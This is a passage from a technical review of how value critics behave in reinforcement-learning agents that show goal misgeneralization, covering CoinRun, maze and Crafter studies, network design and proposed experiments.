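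Retraining only the critic's final weights would be a practical way to tell these apart in CoinRun. A researcher could freeze the layers below and fit new final weights to the rewards of an agent that does collect moved coins. If the new critic's estimates rose at a coin in open ground on unseen levels, the frozen layers must have been encoding the coin, and the original critic had given it too little weight. If the estimates didn't rise, the layers below would have to learn to represent a moved coin in a usable form before the critic could learn to value it.

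## What has been read from critics outside CoinRun?

Nobody appears to have published a critic's value estimates for either maze task or for Keys and Chests in levels that separate the reward from a proxy. Researchers have measured where maze agents go, how much reward they collect and what their networks encode. The most complete reading of a critic outside CoinRun, from October 2026, used Crafter, a survival game in which nobody had separated the reward from a proxy.

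### A maze agent that encodes the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents that differed in how far the cheese could be from the top-right corner during training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it with the cheese elsewhere, in mazes where the mouse's path forks at a "decision square", with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner.

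The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and mostly headed for the top-right region in the others. It reached the cheese more often when the cheese was close to the corner or to the decision square. A statistical model using only three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

One of those distances was the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. This is odd for an agent trained on discounted reward, since the straight-line distance through walls doesn't affect how soon the reward arrives. It also makes the critic harder to interpret, because the on-policy value includes the probability that this particular agent gets the cheese, so even a correct critic's output would depend on the straight-line distance.

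Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of locating the cheese.

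*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer, nearer the output. In ordinary mazes, when one channel in this layer was highly active, the path to the cheese almost always led up. When the channel was just as active in large separated mazes, the mouse still went up 95% of the time but usually didn't find the cheese. Altering this channel raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The network's signal for "up" at this layer evidently responds to the route to the corner as well as the route to the cheese.

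These results all concern the policy. The critic shares the policy's trunk, but as in CoinRun, a signal in the middle layers need not affect the value estimate. Reading the estimate during the same edits would be an easy way to check. If a false cheese signal in those layers raised the estimate, the maze critic would resemble the 2020 CoinRun critic, whose estimate rose when the network mistook a background shape for a coin.

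### Does the policy's favourite move lead to the highest value?

The maze researchers intended to compare the policy and value heads. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects their four posts on this agent (TurnTrout is the online name of Alex Turner, who supervised the project). In the first post, the team asked readers to forecast the results before seeing them, including how often the policy's most probable action also leads to the highest value estimate. If going left leads to a square with a value of 5 and going right to one with a value of 10, the heads agree when the policy favours going right.

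The team asked for separate forecasts of how often the heads would agree at decision squares in separated mazes, at all squares in those mazes, and at the top-right squares of training mazes. One reader gave a 30% chance that the heads would agree at least half the time at the decision squares, and an 80% chance that they would at the top-right squares of training mazes.

There seems to be no published answer. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) wrote in the credits of their main post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, that they were excited to release more work on "value- and policy-head agreement". The later posts covered the statistics of the mouse's choices and how to steer it to the corner, and the paper that followed also concerns the policy.

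The measurement is hard because neighbouring squares have almost the same value. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the correct value for an agent certain to reach the cheese is 9.802 at 20 steps away and 9.792 at 21. The difference is about 0.01, or a thousandth of the reward. A mouse in a corridor 20 steps from the cheese can move to a square 19 steps away or one 21 steps away, and the values of those two squares differ by about 0.02.

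Small errors in the critic can easily reverse that order. The table gives the probability that the critic's output is higher for the square nearer the cheese, assuming that the errors on the two squares are independent and normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the critic's error | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 51% |

An error of 0.1 is only 1% of the reward, but if errors on neighbouring squares were independent, a critic with errors that size would agree with a perfect cheese-seeker only slightly more often than chance. Real errors on neighbouring squares are probably similar, because the two pictures are nearly identical, and the shared part of the error cancels out when the values are compared. If errors of 0.1 had a correlation of 0.99, the probability of agreement would return to 92%. The result therefore depends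 on how much the critic's error varies from one square to the next, which nobody has reported for this agent.

Critics' average error is a little better documented. Raileanu and Fergus found that Procgen agents trained on more levels finished training with a higher value loss, meaning larger errors in the critic's predictions. The maze agent trained on 100,000 levels, so its critic's estimates may well be too imprecise for comparing adjacent squares.

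A policy can be nearly certain about a move even where the critic's values for the two options differ by only a thousandth of the reward, because training adds up small advantages over millions of steps. Low agreement between the actor and the critic could then mean only that the critic is noisy.

High agreement between the mouse's moves and the critic's preferences would also be ambiguous. A mouse that always heads for the corner would agree at every square with a critic that tracked the corner, even though neither would be following the cheese. If the mouse will miss the cheese whichever way it goes, the correct on-policy value is 0 in both directions, so even a very good critic's preference between them would be noise.

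The policy's most probable action is also easy to misidentify. The network has 15 outputs because its design is the same for every game, but the maze has only five distinct actions. Turner and colleagues note that seven outputs correspond to doing nothing, three to each of two other actions, and one to each of the remaining two. A researcher has to add up the probabilities of the outputs for each action before picking the largest total.

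Comparing squares farther apart would help. If a decision square is 20 steps from the cheese, the squares ten steps along each branch have correct values of 9.90 and 9.70 for an agent that reliably reaches the cheese. With independent errors of 0.1, the critic would rank them correctly about 92% of the time instead of 56%. Training mazes could again serve as a baseline.

### Returns, preference scores and targets

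Two recent studies of goal misgeneralization in mazes used agents trained with PPO, so the researchers could have recorded each agent's value estimates, but neither study appears to report them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used three grid mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. The paper reports returns, the reward that agents actually collected. Its training method selects levels with high regret. It estimates regret without the critic, by subtracting the agent's recent average return from either the agent's best return so far in that level or the exact maximum, which a solver calculates.

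In Keys and Chests, the estimate based on past returns worked poorly. Separated levels had few chests, so agents rarely happened to get a return high enough to show what was possible. The paper suggests that future methods might use a value network's predictions to improve the estimate.

The CoinRun results are a reason to be cautious about that suggestion. Suppose a critic tracks the corner, and a researcher uses its output in place of the agent's measured return. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the best possible return might be 0.95, the agent's true return 0 and the critic's output 0.9. The estimated regret would then be 0.05 instead of the true 0.95, and the method would skip a level the agent needed to train on.

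Nobody seems to have examined the critic's value estimates in either version of Keys and Chests. The original experiment described which objects the agent collected, and the 2025 one measured its return.

Brown and Young do write about what their maze agents "value", but they use the word for scores that they fitted to behaviour. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They then gave every object a score so that

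P(agent prefers A to B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ, the logistic function, again squeezes the result between 0 and 1. A difference of 1 between two scores means a 73% preference. The scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of pairs that the researchers had held out, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent. But a score summarises what the actor did and would be the same if someone deleted the critic.

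Brown and Young's agents would suit the value-policy comparison better than the original maze agent. They received +1 for the goal and −0.1 for every other step, so squares one step apart differ in value by 0.1, ignoring discounting. This difference is a tenth of the goal's reward, compared with a thousandth for the original agent, so a critic could make much larger errors and still rank neighbouring squares correctly.

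The Heist study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, gives evidence on how a network encodes several targets. It found that strong negative activations marked the regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects there. A critic could in principle use this signal to estimate how much reward was left. But the study explains how the agent selects its next target, and doesn't establish that the value estimate depends on the signal.

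### Critics in Pong and Crafter

*Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* (Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, 2024) examines the critics of PPO agents trained on two-player Pong, a game without a misplaced reward. The critic's output stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent. That is reasonable while a rally between well-matched players is undecided, but a good critic's estimate should fall shortly before the agent misses. The researchers observed this in a video and did not compare the estimates with the actual discounted rewards.

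A commenter suggested testing Pong with artificial pictures in which the paddle misses the ball by a growing distance. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, applied the same idea to Crafter on a much larger scale. They changed only one element of an observation and checked whether the critic's outputs followed the order that the game's rules imply.

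Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 as its health changes. It has no memory and sees only its surroundings, its inventory and its health, food, water and energy levels. Naderi and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 10 billion steps, then froze the network and recorded 10,000 new episodes.

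For each test, they picked suitable moments from these episodes and made several altered versions of each. A moment counted as a success if the critic's outputs for its versions were in the expected order. The last column of the table gives the success rate expected from a critic with random, independent outputs.

| Change to the observation | Expected result | Moments tested | Success rate | Random critic |
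|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap inventories between early and late scenes | The late inventory lowers the value in both scenes | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond present or absent, iron pickaxe present or absent | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron present or absent, stone pickaxe present or absent | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Replace a ripe plant with an unripe one | Higher value for the ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
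| Remove visible water, at high and low health and water levels | Water adds most when both levels are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| Remove visible cows, at high and low health and food levels | Cows add most when both levels are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either way, and every rate is far above chance. This critic's output clearly depends on particular objects and on the agent's circumstances. But the intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of moments, not variation between training runs, because all the results come from a single run.

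The inventory result shows how a critic without memory can track progress. Each achievement gives reward only once, so an agent that already carries many tools has less reward ahead of it. The value estimate started high and fell towards zero as the inventory filled.

Naderi and colleagues take the diamond result as strong evidence that the critic distinguishes a diamond the agent can collect from one it can't, because collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The expected order is weaker evidence for this than it appears. A critic that added 1 point for any diamond and 0.2 for any pickaxe would also give its highest output when both were present, even if it hadn't learned that the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the diamond. The finding that extra items usually lower the estimate makes this explanation less likely. A more direct test would compare how much the diamond adds to the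 estimate with and without the pickaxe.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the diamond and iron tests. They removed a diamond by replacing it with stone, which the agent can also mine. They also selected moments just before the agent first collected the object, so the tests don't show how the critic responds to a distant diamond or to one the agent goes on to miss.

The method failed for stone, which the agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect. The critic typically valued stone less when the agent had the pickaxe than when it didn't. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the abundance of stone and the strong effect of the inventory. But the critic may have been right and the expected order wrong, because an agent without a wood pickaxe may have more reward left to earn. It can still earn a point for making the pickaxe and another for collecting its first stone, while an agent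 that has the pickaxe has probably already earned the point for making it. The researchers had dealt with the same problem in the diamond and iron tests by leaving out moments when the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe.

The Crafter data also contain something close to the missing value-policy comparison. In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent walked into lava, which ended the episode with no penalty and a further reward of exactly 0. The value estimate just before that step was negative in 71.84% of cases, so by the critic's estimate, ending the episode was better than the policy's usual behaviour. In nearly all the other cases, the estimate must have been positive, which means it favoured carrying on over the fatal step. Some of those steps may have been accidents. When the researchers added a 2-point penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

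These results can't be used to predict how a critic will value misplaced cheese. Agents in Crafter came across diamonds both with and without the pickaxe needed to mine them, so training corrected a critic that overvalued diamonds the agent couldn't mine. The maze agent never saw cheese far from the corner during training, so its critic was never corrected for confusing the two.

### The same test in a maze

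The method would transfer well to the maze because, unlike in CoinRun, every frame shows the whole level, including the cheese, the mouse and the corner.

A researcher would keep the mouse in one place and vary its walking distance to the cheese and to the corner separately. The cheese can be moved without changing the walls. To move the corner, the researcher would open or close passages so that the top-right end of the maze lies somewhere else, while keeping the path to the cheese the same. Mini and colleagues made a similar edit when they raised the highest reachable point of a maze to find out how the network encodes the corner.

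The table shows what two simple critics would output, in game points, when the cheese and the corner are each 10 or 60 steps away. The cheese-tracker outputs the value of cheese at that distance to an agent sure to reach it, and the corner-tracker does the same for the corner.

| Steps to cheese | Steps to corner | Cheese-tracker | Corner-tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 60 | 9.90 | 9.42 |
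| 60 | 10 | 9.42 | 9.90 |
| 60 | 60 | 9.42 | 9.42 |

The middle two rows distinguish the critics, and the difference of about 0.5 is roughly 50 times the difference between adjacent squares. Using all four rows would also show whether the cheese's effect depends on the corner, as the coin's effect seemed to depend on its surroundings in the 2021 CoinRun analysis.

The correct on-policy values could be very different from both columns. If this agent collected the cheese from 10 steps away in 90% of attempts and from 60 steps away in 30%, the correct values would be about 8.9 and 2.8. The researcher would therefore need to compare the critic's output with the average discounted reward from repeated restarts, as in CoinRun.

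Moving the cheese within the usual 5 × 5 corner would provide a baseline. If the critic's output didn't follow the walking distance even there, its failure to do so elsewhere would be weak evidence about the effect of misplacing the cheese. The researcher should report the average size of each change as well as the share of mazes where the values fall in the expected order, because a change of 0.001 and a change of 5 count equally toward that share.

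*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has a test setup that could be reused to study critics in the wider maze. It tested individual policies on 122 mazes with identical walls and starting squares but different cheese positions, and mapped the return for each position. Mapping the critic's value estimate at the starting square in the same way would show where it differs from the return.

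Keys and Chests needs a test more like the one with the diamond and the pickaxe. An extra key is useful only if there are more chests left than keys. A researcher could add one key to the level, first when keys are scarce and then when the agent already holds enough for every chest. A critic that had learned this rule would give a higher output only in the first case, whereas one that tracked keys would do so in both.

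## Would another network, training set or run give the same readings?

Two other groups repeated the CoinRun experiment, and their agents also ran past the moved coin. Neither group reports its critic's output, and none of the later critic studies discussed below tests a moved coin. Langosco and colleagues don't state how many trained agents produced the 950-image comparison or the 114 wall crossings. The 2021 attributions came from the published 2020 network, so the original readings could have come from as few as two networks.

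### What the replications repeated

Shah and colleagues used the same game but changed almost everything else. They trained with V-MPO, a different algorithm that also uses a critic, on nearly 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Koch and colleagues used. Their network has a recurrent layer, which gives the agent memory, just before it splits into policy and value parts. They averaged their results over ten training runs with different random seeds. The average reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so few of the ten agents can have been seeking it. The actor's failure therefore doesn't depend on PPO, a lack of memory or one unlucky run.

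A memory could in principle let this agent's critic keep its estimate low at the end wall after the agent had passed the coin without touching it. But ordinary training does little to teach this, because the agent never misses the coin during training.

Armstrong and colleagues stayed closer to the original, training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Their agent's hit rate was 59% on 50,000 test levels, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 points either way, so the choice of levels is unlikely to explain its small lead over the move-right baseline. That interval leaves out variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't state how many runs there were. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the first paper had used a different baseline, so the two papers' figures don't show whether both agents missed the coin equally often.

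Replicating an agent's behaviour gives only weak evidence about its critic. In ordinary levels, a critic that tracks the coin and one that tracks the wall give the same estimates, so two training runs could produce the same actor but different critics. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a similar difference in the maze, where agents that all preferred yellow relied on different colour channels depending on the random seed.

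### Training with some coins moved

Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin in a random position 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, then tested them with the coin always in a random position. The agents ran past the coin less often as the percentage rose, and 2%, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, was enough to reduce the failure sharply.

Shah and colleagues instead moved the coin a little in most levels. They trained an agent with the coin at 80, 90 or 100% of the level's length, chosen at random, and it learned to collect coins anywhere.

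Neither group measured the critic in these agents, but the training data allow some predictions because a critic that tracks only the wall now makes errors during training. When the agent misses a moved coin and reaches the wall, it receives no reward, so the critic's estimate of 10 is 10 points too high.

Frames of a bare end wall could be common in the training data even if few levels have a moved coin. Suppose the coin is moved in 2% of levels, and the agent misses it in 40% of those and then stands at the wall for 900 steps. If every other level takes 100 steps, these frames make up about 7% of the training data, although fewer than 1% of levels produce them.

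The correction would still take many updates because the critic's training target includes its own output. With the original settings, the target for most bare-wall frames would be only about 0.2 points below an estimate of 10. But training consists of thousands of rounds of play and updating, which should bring the estimate down. In the 950-image comparison, removing the coin at the end of the level made no significant difference to the original agent's critic output, but it should lower the output in an agent trained with 2% of coins moved.

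It's harder to predict what the critic learned in Shah and colleagues' agent. Suppose the coin is at step 80, the wall is at step 100 and the agent reliably collects the coin. At γ = 0.999, the correct value estimate is 9.23 at the start and 10 at the coin. A critic that tracks the wall would estimate 9.05 and 9.80, so it is off by at most about 0.2 points when the agent collects the coin. It makes large errors only when the agent misses the coin, which becomes rare as the actor improves. The actor could therefore learn to seek the coin while the critic still relies heavily on the wall.

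The table gives the predictions of the four candidate critics for an agent that reliably collects moved coins.

| Critic | Coin in open ground, mid-level | End wall with no coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecaster | High, because this agent will collect the coin | Low, unless the agent goes back for the coin |
| Coin-tracker | High | No higher than in mid-level |
| Wall-tracker | The same as without a coin | High |
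| Best-return critic | High | High, because a perfect player would go back |

A high estimate at a coin in open ground would not distinguish the first two critics, since this agent collects such coins. An agent trained with only 1% of coins moved could be more informative. If its critic responded strongly to a coin while its actor still usually ran past it, the critic would be predicting reward that the policy missed.

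This could happen because the actor learns partly from rises in the critic's estimate, so the critic may need to respond to moved coins before the actor learns to approach them from a distance. Reading the critic at all five percentages would test this. Ten runs at each percentage would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, at about 30 per run.

Armstrong and colleagues changed the training data after the agent had learned the ordinary game. Their method, ACE, collected images from 50 separated levels without reward information and constructed two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps, only 0.05% of the original training, and its hit rate rose to 71.70%. The paper reports only the agent's behaviour, but comparing the critic before and after this short retraining could show whether its estimates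 change as quickly.

### Why predicting value takes more information

The network's design could also change the readings. Raileanu and Fergus argue that a critic needs information that an actor doesn't. In their example, two Ninja levels start alike but differ in length, and incidental details such as the background are useful only to the critic. If the actor and critic share layers, the actor also receives those features and may come to depend on them.

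Raileanu and Fergus tested part of this argument by training six PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In Plunder and Maze, agents with larger value errors scored better on new levels. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate value estimates harm the actor, because training on more levels could explain both the larger errors and the better scores. It makes the levels' lengths harder to memorise and teaches more general skills.

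Their experiment with separate networks is more direct. A policy network with no training signal from values learns very little, so they gave it an extra output that predicts the advantage of each action and used a second network to estimate the value. Over ten runs on 200 levels of each Procgen game, this design scored 62% higher than PPO on new levels.

The size of that gain depends on tuning. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same settings for every game, whereas the original result came from settings that varied by game. In their comparison, separate networks beat PPO by 37%. The difference in CoinRun was small, at 9.3 versus 8.8 out of 10.

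When Raileanu and Fergus separated the policy network from the critic, they protected the policy from incidental features, but the critic still tracked level length. In a Ninja level, the critic's estimate rose almost linearly as the agent advanced, while the policy network's advantage predictions showed no such trend.

### What separate trunks learn

Garcin and colleagues measured this specialisation across Procgen using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Besides more information about the training level, a separate critic's features contained 41% more information about future rewards than shared features did, but 48% less about which action led from one frame to the next. A separate actor's features contained 23% more information about that action than shared features did.

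The separate actor's features also contained 37% more information about future reward, although no value loss trained them. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The critic's estimates influence which actions training reinforces and therefore which frames the agent sees, so a critic with its own trunk can still affect what the actor learns. With separate networks, the frames themselves contained more information about value, and the actor's features captured about the same fraction of it as before.

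Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the benefit of separate networks, since PPO with separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. Koch and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less prone to learning a proxy when the true reward is hard to predict. In CoinRun, though, the wall and the coin predict reward equally well during training, so there is no obvious reason a larger network would favour the coin.

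An example from Plunder suggests how a shared trunk could lead both heads to rely on the same cue. The player shoots at pirate ships while a bar on the screen shows the time left. The bar is useful for estimating value, but the policy mainly needs to identify and hit the right ships. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Nafi, Ali and Hsu compared four networks whose policy and value function shared all 15, ten, five or none of their convolutional layers. Only the fully separate design learned Plunder well. In attention maps, the policy of the network with ten shared layers focused on the whole timer bar, while the policy of the fully separate network focused on the end of the bar and the enemy ships.

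Nafi and colleagues suggest that the value objective pulled the partly shared policy towards the bar. The maps support this only weakly, since they cover two moments in one game and the policies also differed in skill. In most of the other games, sharing ten layers did about as well as full separation or better, over five runs each, so the effect of sharing layers appears to depend on the game. The study includes no maps of CoinRun.

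### How the critic's training affects its estimates

Even with the same network, the critic's estimates can depend on how often it trains and on how much data. Moon and colleagues measured the "stiffness" of critics, which indicates whether learning from one frame also improves the estimate for another. For frames s and s′, it is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of their value losses:

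ρ(s, s′) = g(s) · g(s′) / (‖g(s)‖ ‖g(s′)‖)

An update that improves the value estimate for one frame also improves the estimate for the other if ρ is near 1, and worsens it if ρ is negative. Moon and colleagues averaged ρ over pairs from batches of 16,384 frames and found that it fell as the number of training levels rose to 200. They interpret this as the critic increasingly memorising individual frames.

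This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that critics trained on many levels memorise less, but the studies cover different numbers of levels. With 200 levels, a network can still learn incidental features of each one, while with 10,000 it apparently could no longer track their lengths. Low stiffness could also occur without memorisation, if similar frames have conflicting targets. The stiffness result therefore can't be extended with any confidence to critics trained on 100,000 levels.

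The proposed remedy, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient, trains the critic less often but on more data each time. Between updates, a penalty keeps the critic's output close to its previous output. The actor and critic share a trunk throughout. Across the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game, the method scored 84% higher than PPO on new levels. It didn't help in CoinRun, where it scored 8.5 against PPO's 8.8, a difference within the variation between runs.

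Early in training, the critic's estimate at the start of a level was well below the reward the agent went on to collect, though the gap closed later. A low estimate near a moved coin could therefore be partly due to the network having been saved early in training. Comparing the same saved critic's estimates with and without the coin would avoid this problem, as would first checking its accuracy on ordinary levels.

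The most recent of these studies concerns a different kind of sharing. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied the usual practice of training one critic for all levels, whether or not it shares layers with the actor. If z is the level and q(z | s) is the probability of being in that level given what the critic sees, the best such a critic can do is output the average

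V̄(s) = Σ q(z | s) V(s, z)

In the Ninja example, the correct values at the start are 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one, on a 10-point scale. If both levels are equally likely and the critic can't tell them apart, its best estimate is 9.64 for both. This raises the estimated advantage of every action by about 0.12 in the short level and lowers it by about 0.12 in the long one, so a mediocre action in the short level can look better than average and a good action in the long level can look worse than average.

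Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in two versions of CartPole, a pole-balancing game, with different gravity. Over 20 runs, the single critic's estimate for the starting position settled between the correct values for the two versions. They then gave the critic, but not the actor, the number of the current level. The more successful design for Procgen had a separate output for each of the 200 training levels. It raised the average score across the 16 games by 40.8% on 600 new levels. In CoinRun, the score rose from 5.76 to 6.80, with ten runs of each method.

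The CoinRun gain started from a low baseline. Policies that can't see the game score about 5, and Moon and colleagues' PPO agents reached 8.8 after the same 25 million steps on 200 levels. Differences in the network, the settings or the difficulty of the levels could explain why the baseline was lower than 8.8. Two agents described as PPO trained on CoinRun can differ substantially in skill, and their critics' estimates would probably differ too.

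A critic with one output per level would also be difficult to test on a moved coin, because it has no output for a new level. A researcher could move the coin within a training level and read that level's output, but the output may have learned the level's usual length from its scenery. It would then keep rising towards the end of the level wherever the coin was, just as it would if it tracked the wall.

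### From new levels to a moved coin

All of these studies of network design and critic training tested Procgen agents on new levels from the same generator, where the relationship between cues and reward stayed the same. Garcin and colleagues' theory makes this limitation precise. If I(Z; L) is the information that the actor's features Z contain about which of the |L| training levels the agent is in, then

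average return in training levels − average return in new levels ≤ √( 2D² I(Z; L) / |L| )

where D is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns. If the features contain no information about the level, the bound is zero, so the agent does at least as well on new levels as on its training levels. Yet such an agent could still run past every moved coin. In CoinRun, "always go right" requires no knowledge of which level the agent is in.

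Any conclusion about the moved coin is therefore an inference. In the original agents, the shared trunk may be one reason neither head relied on the coin. The value objective helps determine which features the trunk learns, and in ordinary levels the wall was enough to predict the reward. If the trunk represented the coin poorly away from the wall, neither head could make much use of it. But the two heads still responded differently despite sharing a trunk. The critic's estimate fell when the agent was beyond the permeable wall, while the actor kept moving right.

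A separate critic could represent the coin more easily, but ordinary training would still do little to encourage this. The critic might instead use its extra capacity to track backgrounds and other signs of a level's length. This is a particular concern with 200 training levels, and probably less of one with the 100,000 that Koch and colleagues used.

Researchers could test these possibilities by training shared-trunk and separate critics on the same levels, then showing each critic new layouts with and without a moved coin. If only the separate critics responded to the coin, the shared trunk would be the likely reason for the original result. If neither kind responded, the more likely reason would be that ordinary levels never require a critic to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.
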